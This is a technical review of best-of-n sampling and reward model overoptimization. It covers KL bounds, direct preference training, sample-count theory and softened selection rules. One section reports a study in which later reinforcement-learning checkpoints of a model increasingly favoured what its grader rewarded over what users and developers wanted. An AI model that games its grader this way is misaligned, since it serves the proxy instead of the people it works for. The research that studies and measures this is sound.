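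Gui and colleagues add that KL divergence is very hard to estimate over long texts, and that an optimizer penalized using the estimate may learn to exploit errors in it. In their experiments, answer length varied greatly in ways that the estimated KL divergence did not reflect. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it does not need an estimate to limit how far it moves from the original model.

Best-of-n and a trained policy with the same average KL divergence can also differ in how that divergence varies across prompts. Best-of-n has nearly the same KL divergence on every prompt with long, varied answers. A trained policy could stay close to the reference model on 90% of prompts and move 50 nats away on the other 10%, for an average of only about 5 nats. Its answers to that 10% could be badly overoptimized.

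Researchers can instead compare methods at the same average proxy reward, which brought the curves for best-of-n and PPO much closer together in the 2022 experiments. This comparison shows how much of the apparent improvement is real, without distortion from KL divergence caused by changes that don't affect the score. But two methods with the same average can still improve answers in different ways. An average gain of one point could come from a one-point gain on every answer or a ten-point gain on one answer in ten.

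In the four-answer example, matching on proxy reward hardly helps. When the overrated answer has a score of 9, a tilted distribution with the same average proxy reward as best-of-4 has a true reward of 5.19, against 5.90 for best-of-4, because it puts more probability on the overrated answer. A fair comparison needs the true reward at several levels of both KL divergence and proxy reward, along with the range of results across prompts.

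### Training directly on preferences

The best-known method for training a policy directly on comparisons, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), uses the policy's own density ratio as a score:

score(y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

It then fits these scores to human choices with the Bradley-Terry model. In theory, the optimum is the same tilted distribution that KL-penalized reinforcement learning aims for. But the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in each pair, so training can reduce the probability of both answers as long as it reduces that of the worse one more. The lost probability then goes to other answers.

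Gui and colleagues compared this kind of training with best-of-8. Their reference model was Pythia 2.8B, an open language model they had fine-tuned on preferred answers. They trained it on dialogue and summarization with DPO and a related method, IPO, at several penalty strengths. DPO and IPO could match the win rate of best-of-8, but their answers were then nearly twice as long on average as the reference model's.

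The researchers' own method, BoNBoN, trains a model to imitate best-of-n with two losses. One makes the best of each set of eight answers more likely. The other compares the best answer with the worst and sets a target for how far apart their log density ratios should be:

(n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

This is the average difference under best-of-n itself, which is 18.2 nats for n = 8. Training on the best answers alone produced only a small improvement, and training on the pairs alone tended to produce very long answers. Training with both losses produced a high win rate with little change in length.

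The experiment can't show which method overoptimizes more, because the same reward model chose the best of the eight answers and judged the final win rates. The proxy reward and the true reward were therefore identical. The longer answers show that methods with equal win rates can have very different side effects, but Gui and colleagues didn't test whether people would like those answers less.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* did measure a decline. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC. For each combination, they tried seven values of β, which produced different KL divergences, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

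The win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, much as it does when a policy is optimized against an explicit reward model. Under weak KL penalties, most of the largest models did best after only a quarter of the first epoch. At the same β, the smallest model moved much farther from its reference model than the larger ones did, and its performance began to decline almost immediately. IPO was less prone to overoptimization than DPO or SLiC, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization.

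The researchers also tried penalizing length. The penalty changed how win rate varied with KL divergence but didn't prevent the decline, and may have made it worse, so wordiness wasn't the only cause of overoptimization. The study shows that the safe amount of KL divergence depends on the model and the training method, though it compares training methods with one another rather than with best-of-n.

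### Changes in what the model tries to do

Reinforcement learning can also change how a model behaves when nobody is selecting its answers. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for one such change in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), asking whether training makes a model pursue whatever it believes its grader rewards.

The researchers trained models on synthetic documents that gave the grader one preference and the users or developers the opposite one, so the model could not satisfy both. If the documents had said only that the grader prefers one style of code, for example, the model might have adopted that style because it assumed that users like it too.

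They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. The experiment covered only one run and had no best-of-n comparison, but selection alone could not have had this effect, because best-of-n does not change the model, and any effect it has disappears when the developer stops selecting.

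This protection no longer applies once a developer trains the model on selected answers, as BOND and BoNBoN do. KL divergence may not reveal the change. On prompts where the grader's scores match the user's preferences, a model that optimizes for the grader's score can write the same answers as one that optimizes for helping the user, so the KL divergence between them can be zero.

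## 2025–2026: What determines the best number of samples

The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted in 2022 gives the best n only after someone has measured gold rewards at many values of n. Later theorists try to derive the best n from properties of the reference model and the reward model. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) relate it to how often the reference model writes good answers and how large the reward model's errors are. Sriraman and Block use a different measure of quality and reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n.

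### Coverage and reward model error

Huang and colleagues fix one prompt and compare best-of-n with a better policy π*, the comparator. The gap between the two policies' average true rewards is the regret. How hard it is to match the comparator depends on coverage, which they measure with the comparator's average density ratio over its own answers:

C = E[π*(y) / π_ref(y)], with y drawn from π*

Suppose the reference model solves a math problem once in 16 attempts, and the comparator returns only correct solutions, in the same proportions as the reference model. Every correct solution is then 16 times as likely under the comparator, so C = 16. If the reference model succeeded only once in 100 attempts, its coverage would be poorer and C would rise to 100.

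The second quantity is the mean squared error of the proxy reward r̂ against the true reward r*, averaged over the reference model's answers:

ε² = E[(r̂(y) − r*(y))²], with y drawn from π_ref

The reward model may make larger errors on the answers that selection favors. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average error to ε√C under a policy with coverage coefficient C. For best-of-n, C is one plus the chi-squared divergence and is at most roughly n/2, so the average error on selected answers can grow in proportion to √n.

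Flawed scores also limit methods other than best-of-n. Huang and colleagues prove that when C is at least 16, any procedure that uses only samples, their probabilities and their proxy scores has a regret of at least ε√C/4 in some cases. More computation doesn't lower this bound, because the scores don't contain the information needed to do better.

### Search against overoptimization

For rewards between 0 and 1, the regret of best-of-n is at most a constant times

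C log(1/ε)/n + ε√n,

provided n is large enough compared with C log(1/ε). The first term is the cost of searching too little. The comparator puts at most C/M of its probability on answers with a density ratio above M. Leaving those aside, about M log(1/ε) draws from the reference model will almost certainly include one that could pass for a draw from the comparator. Best-of-n returns an answer from the same set with at least as high a proxy score. With n draws, M is n/log(1/ε), and the part left aside costs at most C log(1/ε)/n.

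The second term is the loss from overoptimization. Suppose 99% of answers have a true reward of 0.5 and the reward model scores them correctly. The other 1% are worthless, with a true reward of 0, but the reward model scores them just above 0.5. The mean squared error is about 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, and its square root, ε, is 0.05. Best-of-10 returns a worthless answer about 10% of the time and loses about 0.05 on average compared with an ordinary answer. Best-of-100 returns one 63% of the time and loses 0.32. The second term for n = 100 is 0.05 × √100 = 0.5, which is not far from the actual loss.

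To find the n that minimizes the bound, ignore the logarithm and the unknown constant and set the derivative to zero:

−C/n² + ε/(2√n) = 0, so n = (2C/ε)^(2/3)

An eightfold reduction in ε therefore allows four times as many samples, but it is hard to achieve because the mean squared error must be 64 times smaller. A harder problem with a C eight times larger also calls for four times as many samples. The table shows the result for C = 16.

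| ε | Best n | Bound on regret at that n | ε√C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 54 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 217 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 0.00125 | 869 | 0.055 | 0.005 |

The last column is the limit for any method using the scores, apart from a constant factor. It falls eightfold from one row to the next, while the bound for best-of-n falls only fourfold. The best-of-n bound therefore becomes a larger multiple of the limit as reward models improve.

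### When best-of-n falls short of the limit

Huang and colleagues show that for every n there is a case with good coverage in which the regret of best-of-n is at least about ε^(2/3), up to logarithms, so a better proof could not close this gap. The difficult case can depend on n, so a developer who knows C and ε but nothing else about the errors can't choose an n that always reaches the limit.

In best-of-n, n controls both how much the method searches and how exposed it is to the reward model's errors. With good coverage, any method needs about 1/ε samples to be sure of reaching the limit. If ε is 0.01, that is about 100 samples, but at n = 100 the overoptimization term for best-of-n is 0.1, ten times ε. Fewer samples would reduce this term but leave more good answers undiscovered. Huang and colleagues reach the limit with a different selection rule, which has a setting for caution that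 is separate from n.

Best-of-n does better under a stricter kind of coverage, which uses the largest density ratio of any answer, C∞, instead of the average. The bound on regret becomes, again up to a constant,

e^(−n/C∞) + ε√n.

Each draw can now be treated as a draw from the comparator with probability 1/C∞, so the chance of having no such draw among the n falls exponentially as n grows. The recommended n is about C∞ log(1/ε), and the regret at that n is about ε√(C∞ log(1/ε)). Apart from the logarithm, this regret depends on ε in the same way as the limit for any method. The recommended n also depends much less on the reward model. With C∞ = 16, reducing ε from 0.08 to 0.01 raises the recommended n only from about 40 to 74.

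In the math example, C and C∞ are both 16, because every correct solution becomes more likely by the same factor. They can also differ greatly. Suppose the comparator gives a probability of 0.1% to an answer that the reference model writes once in a million draws, and otherwise resembles the reference model. C is then about 2, but C∞ is 1,000. A guarantee based on C∞ would require thousands of samples because of an answer that the comparator hardly ever returns.

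### Accuracy with 8,192 samples

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-n on questions with right and wrong answers. They generated about 20,000 answers per question and repeatedly drew smaller sets from them to simulate different values of n. The table gives the relative change in accuracy from a single answer to best-of-8,192 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and MATH, a harder set. Each column is a reward model, ordered from smallest to largest.

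| Task and reference model | OpenAssistant, 1.4B | Gemma-based, 2B | Llama-based, 3B | ArmoRM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| GSM8K, Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +1.2% | +5.7% | +5.9% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3B | −4.4% | +11.5% | +27.4% | +30.5% |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |
| MATH, Phi-3-Mini | +3.3% | +15.4% | +41.7% | +21.7% |
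| MATH, Phi-3-Small | −4.9% | +5.3% | +20.0% | +8.4% |
| MATH, Mistral 7B | −20.1% | +47.5% | +133.1% | +102.1% |

With the OpenAssistant reward model, accuracy on GSM8K rose with n and then fell, ending below the accuracy of a single answer for all four reference models. With the other reward models, the same 8,192 samples improved accuracy in every case. For Mistral 7B on MATH, accuracy either fell by a fifth or more than doubled, depending on the reward model. Size was only a rough guide to a reward model's quality, since the 3-billion-parameter model beat the larger ArmoRM in every MATH comparison.

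Standard errors were between 0.9 and 2.1 percentage points on GSM8K and between 3.5 and 12.2 on MATH, so some of the smaller changes on MATH could be noise. The researchers also used about 200 college math and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. On this small set, results for the OpenAssistant model ranged from −5.6% to +16.8%, with standard errors of 5.5 to 10.4 points. A gain at n = 8,192 doesn't rule out overoptimization, because accuracy could have been higher at a smaller n.

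In some of the experiments, accuracy kept rising with n. On one GSM8K problem the researchers examined, ArmoRM gave its highest scores only to correct answers, so best-of-n would return a correct answer once n was large enough, and more samples would not hurt accuracy. The term ε√n in the bound still grows with n, because it allows for the worst arrangement of errors with a given ε.

### Win rate and ranking errors

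In March 2026, Sriraman and Block replaced the measures of both quality and error. They measure a policy's quality by its win rate against the reference model under the true reward, and the reward model's error by how often it misorders two of the reference model's answers. In this pairwise error, ε_pw, a tie under only one of the two rewards counts as half an error.

Coverage changes too. For a cap M on the density ratio, they use

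E_M = E[max(π*(y)/π_ref(y) − M, 0)], with y drawn from π_ref.

This is the share of the comparator's probability that lies above the cap. It is zero if no answer is more than M times as likely under the comparator. The comparator's win rate exceeds that of best-of-n by at most a constant times

n ε_pw log(1/ε_pw) + E_M, where M = n/log(1/ε_pw).

The first term reflects the n-fold limit on ranking errors. The second shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include rare answers. Ignoring logarithms, the bound is roughly n ε_pw + C/n, since E_M is at most C/M. It is smallest at n = √(C/ε_pw), so an eightfold reduction in pairwise error increases this n by a factor of about 2.8.

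No method can improve on this guarantee by more than a logarithmic factor. The proof uses a reward model whose scores don't distinguish a small set of excellent answers from the rest. The comparator returns these answers unusually often, but no method can identify them from the proxy scores alone. Sriraman and Block also show that even with a perfect reward model, matching a comparator with density ratios up to M can take about M samples, whatever the method. By this standard, well-tuned best-of-n is close to the best possible in both quality and computation.

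Too large an n causes overoptimization. Suppose the reward model ranks answers perfectly, except that it gives its highest score to a worthless kind of answer that appears once in 1,000 draws. The win rate of best-of-n peaks at 94% when n = 31, falls to 37% at n = 1,000, and is close to zero at n = 10,000. If the worthless kind of answer appeared once in 8,000 draws, the peak would move to about n = 89, roughly 2.8 times as many samples.

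### Which measure to use

The two analyses are compatible because the same change can affect average reward much more than win rate. Suppose every ordinary answer has a reward of 1, and a new policy returns an answer with a reward of 100 in 5% of cases. The average reward rises from 1 to 5.95, but the win rate against ordinary answers rises only from 50% to 52.5%. Huang and colleagues prove best-of-n suboptimal using cases that depend on rare answers whose rewards strongly affect the average. Sriraman and Block point out that such answers hardly change the win rate.

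The measures of reward model error can differ just as sharply. Multiplying every proxy score by ten does not change the result of best-of-n or the pairwise error, but it can greatly increase the squared error. Conversely, if many answers are almost equally good, tiny errors in their scores can scramble their order, which produces a large pairwise error but a negligible squared error.

Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is usually the more natural measure when people judge answers by comparison, as they do for conversation or creative writing. Reward models learn from comparisons too, and nobody observes a true numerical reward. This is a good argument for a chatbot whose developer wants users to prefer its answers to those of an earlier version. But win rate ignores how much better or worse an answer is. In the worthless-answer example, best-of-31 wins 94% of comparisons but returns a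 worthless answer about 3% of the time, up from 0.1%. If those answers were dangerous medical advice, that increase would matter more than the win rate. Average reward is the better measure when the sizes of gains and losses matter and someone can quantify them, such as the running time of a program or the cost of a mistake. Sriraman and Block also prove that a low pairwise error does not guarantee a good average reward.

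When answers are simply right or wrong, the choice between accuracy and win rate as the measure hardly matters. An increase of 10 percentage points in accuracy raises the win rate by 5 points, so both measures rank policies in the same order. Well-tuned best-of-n is then nearly optimal under both analyses, so the accuracy experiments can't settle the dispute. Huang and colleagues expect best-of-n's disadvantage to be clearer under finer grading, for example when a grader checks the whole proof as well as the final answer.

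Many public leaderboards measure win rates against a strong outside model instead of the reference model. Sriraman and Block extend their bound to this case, but the ranking-error term is multiplied by L, the largest density ratio of the outside model to the reference model. If the outside model produces some answers up to 100 times as often as the reference model, that term becomes 100 times larger.

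### Can true reward have more than one peak?

A 2025 preprint by Khalaf and colleagues gives a theorem about how average true reward changes with n in best-of-n and some related methods. It states that if the true reward is bounded and never negative, its average either moves in one direction as n grows or has exactly one turning point. For a developer choosing n, this means that once average quality has risen and started to fall, it won't recover at a larger n.

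That condition is too weak. Suppose the true reward of an answer at proxy percentile u is

r(u) = 1 + sin(log(1 − u)).

This reward always lies between 0 and 2, but it oscillates infinitely often toward the top of the proxy ranking, with each oscillation covering a smaller share of the answers than the last. Averaging it over the density n uⁿ⁻¹ gives the true reward of best-of-n, which is close to 1 − 0.52 sin(log n + 0.30) for large n.

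| n | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.40 |
| 82 | 1.52 |
| 1,900 | 0.48 |
| 44,000 | 1.52 |

Average quality keeps oscillating as n grows, with each peak at a value of n about 535 times the previous one. Quality can therefore recover after it falls beyond n = 82.

The proof in the preprint's appendix relies on a variation-diminishing theorem, which limits how often an average can change sign as the sampling distribution shifts. The theorem requires the function being averaged to stay fixed, but in the proof that function changes with n, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

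A single peak does follow if r(u) rises up to some percentile a and falls after it. Let A(n) be the average true reward of best-of-n. For a smooth r, integration by parts gives its slope, treating n as continuous:

A′(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ (−log u) r′(u) du

We can divide both sides by aⁿ. As n grows, (u/a)ⁿ shrinks for u < a, where r′ is positive, and grows for u > a, where r′ is negative. A′(n)/aⁿ can therefore only decrease, so once the average starts to fall, it never rises again.

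An example from Khalaf and colleagues meets this condition. Its true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which peaks at about the 92nd percentile. If the reward is scaled so that its peak is 1, its average is 0.19 for a single sample, 0.68 at n = 12 and n = 13, and 0.27 at n = 100.

Although the theorem's title refers to the "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", true reward can keep rising as n increases. This happens if r(u) rises all the way up to the highest u. Khalaf and colleagues list four possible outcomes: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and a decline from the start.

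They predict the outcome from the slope of r(u) at its two ends, but the slope at the bottom can mislead. Suppose r(u) rises linearly from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the 10th percentile, then falls linearly to 0 at the top. Their rule predicts that the average true reward will rise and then fall as n grows, but it drops from 0.50 with one sample to 0.37 with best-of-2. The slope at the top is more informative, because if r(u) falls there, the average true reward must eventually fall too, though perhaps only at an n larger than anyone would use.

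The single-peak condition is plausible when a reward model is reliable over most of its range and overrates only the very highest-scoring answers. It is less plausible for a single prompt with a few distinct kinds of mistake. In the riddle that Gao and colleagues used, gold reward rose, fell and rose again, which shows how best-of-n can select different kinds of answer as n grows, although those were single answers rather than averages. A developer who uses the same n for every prompt needs the condition to hold only for r(u) averaged over prompts, which is likely to be smoother. HedgeTune, the calibration method that Khalaf and colleagues base on their theorem, searches for a point where the slope is zero, so it could return the wrong one if there are several.

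### From a bound to a number

A developer cannot use any of these results to calculate how many samples to draw for a given prompt, because the bounds hold only up to unspecified constants. If the constant on the overoptimization term in Huang and colleagues' bound were eight times larger, the recommended n would be four times smaller.

The coverage coefficient C is also unknown, because it depends on which answers are truly good. A stronger comparator usually has a larger C, so the bound gives a larger n, even though the n that produces the best answers hasn't changed.

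Estimating ε for a single prompt would require the true rewards of many answers to it. Even with 100 careful judgments, there is about a 90% chance of missing an error that occurs once in 1,000 answers, yet such an error could dominate the result at n = 1,000. A developer with reliable judgments of so many answers could simply return the best one.

The best number of samples also depends on the direction of the reward model's errors, so even exact values of C and ε would not be enough to determine it. In the earlier example with ε = 0.05, the reward model overrated one answer in 100 by 0.5, and best-of-100 lost 0.32 on average. If it had underrated one answer in 100 by the same amount, ε would be the same, but best-of-100 would almost never return the underrated answer.

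The bound can also be too loose to be useful. In the first row of the table for C = 16, it allows a regret of 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, even without the logarithm and the unknown constant. It still roughly predicts that, other things being equal, the best n is larger when good answers are rarer and when the reward model is better. But the reward model may also make larger errors on hard prompts, which would lower the best n.

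## 2025–2026: Soft, randomized and regularized versions of best-of-n

In plain best-of-n, n sets both how much computation a prompt receives and how strongly selection optimizes against the reward model. Several newer selection rules let developers control the two separately. Most still draw and score n answers, but they don't always return the one with the highest proxy reward.

A batch of eight answers from the four-answer example in the first section shows how the rules differ.

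| Answer | Copies in the batch | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and wrong | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but vague | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Correct and clear | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Long, confident and wrong | 1 | 9 | 1 |

Plain best-of-8 returns the long, wrong answer, for a true reward of 1. A random pick from the batch would average 4.1.

### Soft best-of-n

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) replaces the maximum with a random draw from the n answers. The probability of selecting an answer with proxy reward r is proportional to e^(λr), so the rule is a uniform pick at λ = 0 and approaches plain best-of-n as λ grows. That paper uses λ for the temperature, which is 1/λ here, and other papers write β for the inverse temperature.

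In the batch of eight, λ = 0.5 gives the long, wrong answer a 48% chance and the two clear answers a combined 35%, for an average true reward of 4.0. At λ = 0.25, the average is 4.4. Softening avoids most of the loss in true reward from always picking the top-scoring answer, but in this batch it does little better than picking at random.

The rule approximates the tilted distribution, the exact optimum of KL-regularized reward maximization. Under soft best-of-n, the probability of an answer y is

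π_ref(y) × E[e^(λr(y)) / A],

where A is the average of e^(λr) over a batch that contains y and n − 1 other draws. The tilted distribution has the same form, except that it divides by the average over all possible answers. As n grows, the batch average settles down to the full average and the two distributions converge. Mayrink Verdun and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from soft best-of-n is at most

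log(1 + V/n),

where V is the variance of e^(λr) under the reference model divided by its squared mean. The divergence therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, and they also show that no faster rate holds in general.

For rewards between 0 and 1, V is at most sinh²(λ/2), which grows exponentially with λ. At n = 64, the bound is 0.02 nats for λ = 2 but 4.5 nats for λ = 10. To keep the divergence below ε, it is enough that

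λ ≤ log(1 + 4nε).

With ε = 0.1, this allows λ up to 3.3 at n = 64 and up to 7.8 at n = 6,400, so using a hundred times as many samples little more than doubles the maximum λ.

Unlike plain best-of-n, the soft rule uses the distances between scores. In one of the paper's examples, three possible answers have probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.42 nats and an average reward of 0.24, while a tilted distribution with the same divergence averages 0.32. Best-of-4 often returns the second answer, although the third has five times the reward. The tilted distribution's advantage depends on the distances between scores being accurate.

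### When smoothing beats the maximum

Plain best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was under the reference model. Softening tightens this limit. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, a 2025 workshop paper that the ICLR conference published in 2026, Aminian and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of soft best-of-n from the reference model is at most

log[n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−λR))]

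for rewards between 0 and R. The fraction inside the logarithm also limits the density ratio. An answer gains most when it has the highest possible reward and all the others in the batch have a reward of zero, and in that case its probability rises by exactly this factor.

With R = 1 and λ = 2, the limit is 6.7 at n = 64 and 7.3 at n = 1,000, and it never exceeds e² (about 7.4). If the reference model writes a badly overrated answer once in 1,000 draws, this rule returns it less than 0.75% of the time at any n, while best-of-1,000 returns it up to 63% of the time. The same limit applies to rare good answers, so extra samples also stop helping to find those.

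Aminian and colleagues also bound the soft rule's regret against the best possible policy. For very large n, the bound is

(√C₁ + √C₂) √ε_λ + (log C₂)/λ.

C₁ is one divided by the reference probability of the answers with the top proxy reward, and C₂ is the same for the answers with the top true reward. The error ε_λ ranges from the ordinary mean squared error at λ = 0 to the largest squared error of any answer as λ → ∞. For the plain maximum, the second term is zero, but the first contains that largest squared error. Smoothing therefore gives a smaller bound when it reduces the first term by more than (log C₂)/λ. With a perfect reward model, the first term is zero and the maximum is the better choice.

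Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the reward model overrates one answer in 1,000 by 1, giving it the top score, and scores the rest correctly. If 10% of answers are truly the best, the regret bound is 34.8 for the plain maximum and 3.1 for soft selection at λ = 2. Regret can't exceed 1 on this scale, so neither bound can be used to estimate how well the rules would do.

In one experiment, a language model with one billion parameters answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, and another language model judged the selected answers. With a weak reward model, plain best-of-n selected worse answers when n was large, and a soft version of best-of-n reduced this decline.

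### A random number of samples

Khalaf and colleagues keep the maximum but make n random. Their rule, Best-of-Poisson, draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with the result. Averaging the best-of-n density n uⁿ⁻¹ over the possible values of n gives

(μu + 1) e^(μ(u − 1))

for an answer at proxy percentile u. This is close to the exponential shape of a tilted distribution, and Khalaf and colleagues found numerically how close. When proxy rewards are uniform on [0,1], the rule needs at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence than the tilted distribution with the same average reward.

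Best-of-Poisson improves only slightly on plain best-of-n, because best-of-4 is only 0.019 nats above the minimum for its average percentile. Best-of-Poisson gets within 0.001 nats of that minimum but needs an average of 4.7 samples instead of 4. Like best-of-n, it depends only on the order of the scores, so for other score distributions it approximates a tilt toward high percentiles rather than high raw scores.

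It also doesn't separate computation from selection pressure, because a larger μ means both more samples and stronger selection. The top answer can become μ + 1 times as likely, and μ + 1 is also the average number of samples. But μ can take any value, so a developer can adjust the pressure smoothly with one parameter.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the soft and Poisson rules in two experiments. In the first, they generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post with Pythia 1.4B and scored them with a reward model, which served as the proxy. They set the true reward equal to the proxy reward except among the highest-scoring summaries, where they made the true reward fall as the proxy reward rose. When only the top 5% were reversed in this way, soft best-of-n with the best λ had an average true reward about 10% higher than plain best-of-n from about n = 50 onward.

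That comparison holds n fixed. At n = 50, about 92% of batches contain an answer from the corrupted top 5%, so plain best-of-n already over-optimizes the reward model. A developer could have avoided much of the loss by drawing fewer samples.

The second experiment used the data from the replication by Coste and colleagues, with 12,600 answers per prompt. A reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold model, and Khalaf and colleagues trained small proxies on its judgments, reversing 25% of the labels in some runs. Where plain best-of-n rose and then fell, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the same peak and stayed there as n grew. In runs where the proxy was always at odds with the gold reward, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the proxy.

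### Chi-squared regularization

The soft rule limits the density ratio to e^(λR), which is still very large when λ is large. Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which punishes large density ratios much more. Their ideal policy maximizes

E[r̂(y)] − (β/2) χ²(π ‖ π_ref),

where r̂ is the proxy reward. The best density ratio for an answer is

max(0, (r̂(y) − t)/β),

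with the threshold t set so that the ratios average one under the reference model. An answer that scores below t is never returned, and above t the ratio grows in a straight line rather than exponentially.

The algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, first estimates the threshold t from a batch of n answers. For the batch of eight with β = 2, t is 3.4. The density ratios are 0 for the short, wrong answers, 0.8 for the vague ones, 1.8 for the clear ones and 2.8 for the long, wrong one, and their average over the batch is 1.

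The algorithm then considers answers one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its ratio. On a ten-point scale the largest possible ratio is (10 − 3.4)/2 = 3.3, so it accepts a vague answer 24% of the time, a clear one 55% and the long, wrong one 85%. It returns the first answer it accepts. If it accepts none of the n, it draws one more and returns that. If answers continue to be drawn in the same proportions, it returns a vague answer 20% of the time, a clear one 45% and the long, wrong one 35%, for an average true reward of 4.95.

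Rejection sampling is practical here because the density ratio never gets much larger than R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the algorithm needs a small multiple of 10 samples. The same procedure could require about e¹⁰, or 22,000, samples for a KL-regularized policy.

For a policy with coverage coefficient C and a reward model with root-mean-square error ε, the regret is at most a constant times

ε√C + βC + ε²/β,

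provided that n is at least about R/β, apart from a logarithmic factor. The second term is the cost of too much caution, and the third is the cost of too little. Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal to ε√C, which is the limit for any method that uses these scores. With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, each term is 0.04, while the bound for plain best-of-n with its best n was 0.22.

This guarantee requires about √C/ε = 400 samples, again ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with 217 for plain best-of-n. It also holds at any larger n. Huang and colleagues note that quality that starts above the bound can still fall as n grows, but not below the bound. Choosing the best β requires knowing C and ε, which are normally unknown.

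The researchers compared the rule with best-of-8,192. The table gives the relative change in accuracy compared with a single answer from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft language model.

| Reward model | GSM8K, chi-squared rule | GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | MATH, chi-squared rule | MATH, best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 1.4B | +0.9% | −5.6% | +3.4% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-based, 2B | +5.6% | +4.1% | +18.4% | +15.4% |
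| Llama-based, 3B | +12.0% | +12.1% | +41.5% | +41.7% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | +12.4% | +13.1% | +26.7% | +21.7% |

Standard errors were about one percentage point on GSM8K and four on MATH, so the only clear difference is for OpenAssistant on GSM8K, where plain best-of-n overoptimized. The comparison also favors the new rule, because the researchers used its best β but kept n at 8,192 for plain best-of-n. It therefore tests whether the new rule protects against overoptimization at a large n, rather than whether it improves on plain best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

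Later papers are less favorable to the chi-squared rule. Sriraman and Block report that well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better in practice, either in quality or in the number of samples it needed, even though Block helped design the rule. But all the tasks tested have right-or-wrong answers, which leave little room to improve on well-tuned best-of-n.

### A random pick from the top fraction

Sriraman and Block suggest a simpler rule for win rates. It draws n answers, keeps the n/M with the highest proxy reward, and returns one of them at random. In the batch of eight, M = 2 keeps the long, wrong answer, both clear ones and one vague one, whose true rewards average 5.5. With M = 8, the rule is the same as best-of-8.

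The rule follows from a penalty on any probability that exceeds a cap of M times the reference model's. The penalty is as large as the greatest possible reward, so exceeding the cap never improves the objective. The best policy therefore gives the highest-ranked answers as much probability as the cap allows and gives the rest none, which is the same as sampling from the top 1/M of the reference model's answers. Its KL divergence from the reference model is log M when no scores tie.

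A fixed score threshold produces the same policy, but here the threshold adapts to each prompt, so it is always reachable.

The comparator's win rate exceeds that of the new rule by at most a constant times

E_M + M ε_pw + 1/n,

where ε_pw is the pairwise error and E_M is the share of the comparator's probability above the cap. In the bound for plain best-of-n, the ranking-error term grows with n. Here it grows with M, and a larger n only reduces the last term.

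In the earlier example, where a worthless answer appears once in 1,000 draws, the win rate of plain best-of-n peaked at 94% and fell to 37% at n = 1,000. With M = 22, the top-fraction rule wins about 96% of the time at n = 1,000 and stays there as n grows. That is about two percentage points better than plain best-of-n at its best n, and about 59 points better than plain best-of-n at n = 1,000.

Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-n to remain dominant when quality doesn't need to hold up as n increases, since M requires tuning just as n does. They also prove that the chi-squared rule can do arbitrarily worse than the top-fraction rule on win rate, even with the best β. This is because the chi-squared rule depends on the distances between scores, which a reward model can get badly wrong even when it ranks answers almost perfectly.

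### Favoring typical answers

The rules so far weaken the influence of a high score without asking whether it is plausible. Another approach adds information about the answer itself. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, return the answer with the highest value of

proxy reward + b × average similarity to the answers in the batch.

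At b = 0 this is plain best-of-n, and at very large b it ignores the reward and returns the most typical answer.

Suppose that in the batch of eight, identical answers have a similarity of 1, vague and clear correct answers have a similarity of 0.8, and all other pairs have 0.2. The average similarity is then 0.55 for a clear answer and 0.30 for the long, wrong one. At b = 10, a clear answer scores 12.5 and the long, wrong answer scores 12.0, so the rule picks a clear answer, with a true reward of 8. At b = 7, the long, wrong answer still wins. The rule works here because the overrated answer is unlike the others in the batch, so it would also penalize a correct answer that appeared only once among many similar mistakes.

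*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the method, one based on KL divergence and one based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. The similarity term corresponds to the Wasserstein version. Jinnai and colleagues found that the KL version didn't improve on plain best-of-n in most cases. Its penalty depends on the probability of an exact wording, so "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" count as completely different answers. For one question about Broadway actors, the penalties of 128 sampled answers ranged from 627 to 5,870 nats, large enough to outweigh the reward.

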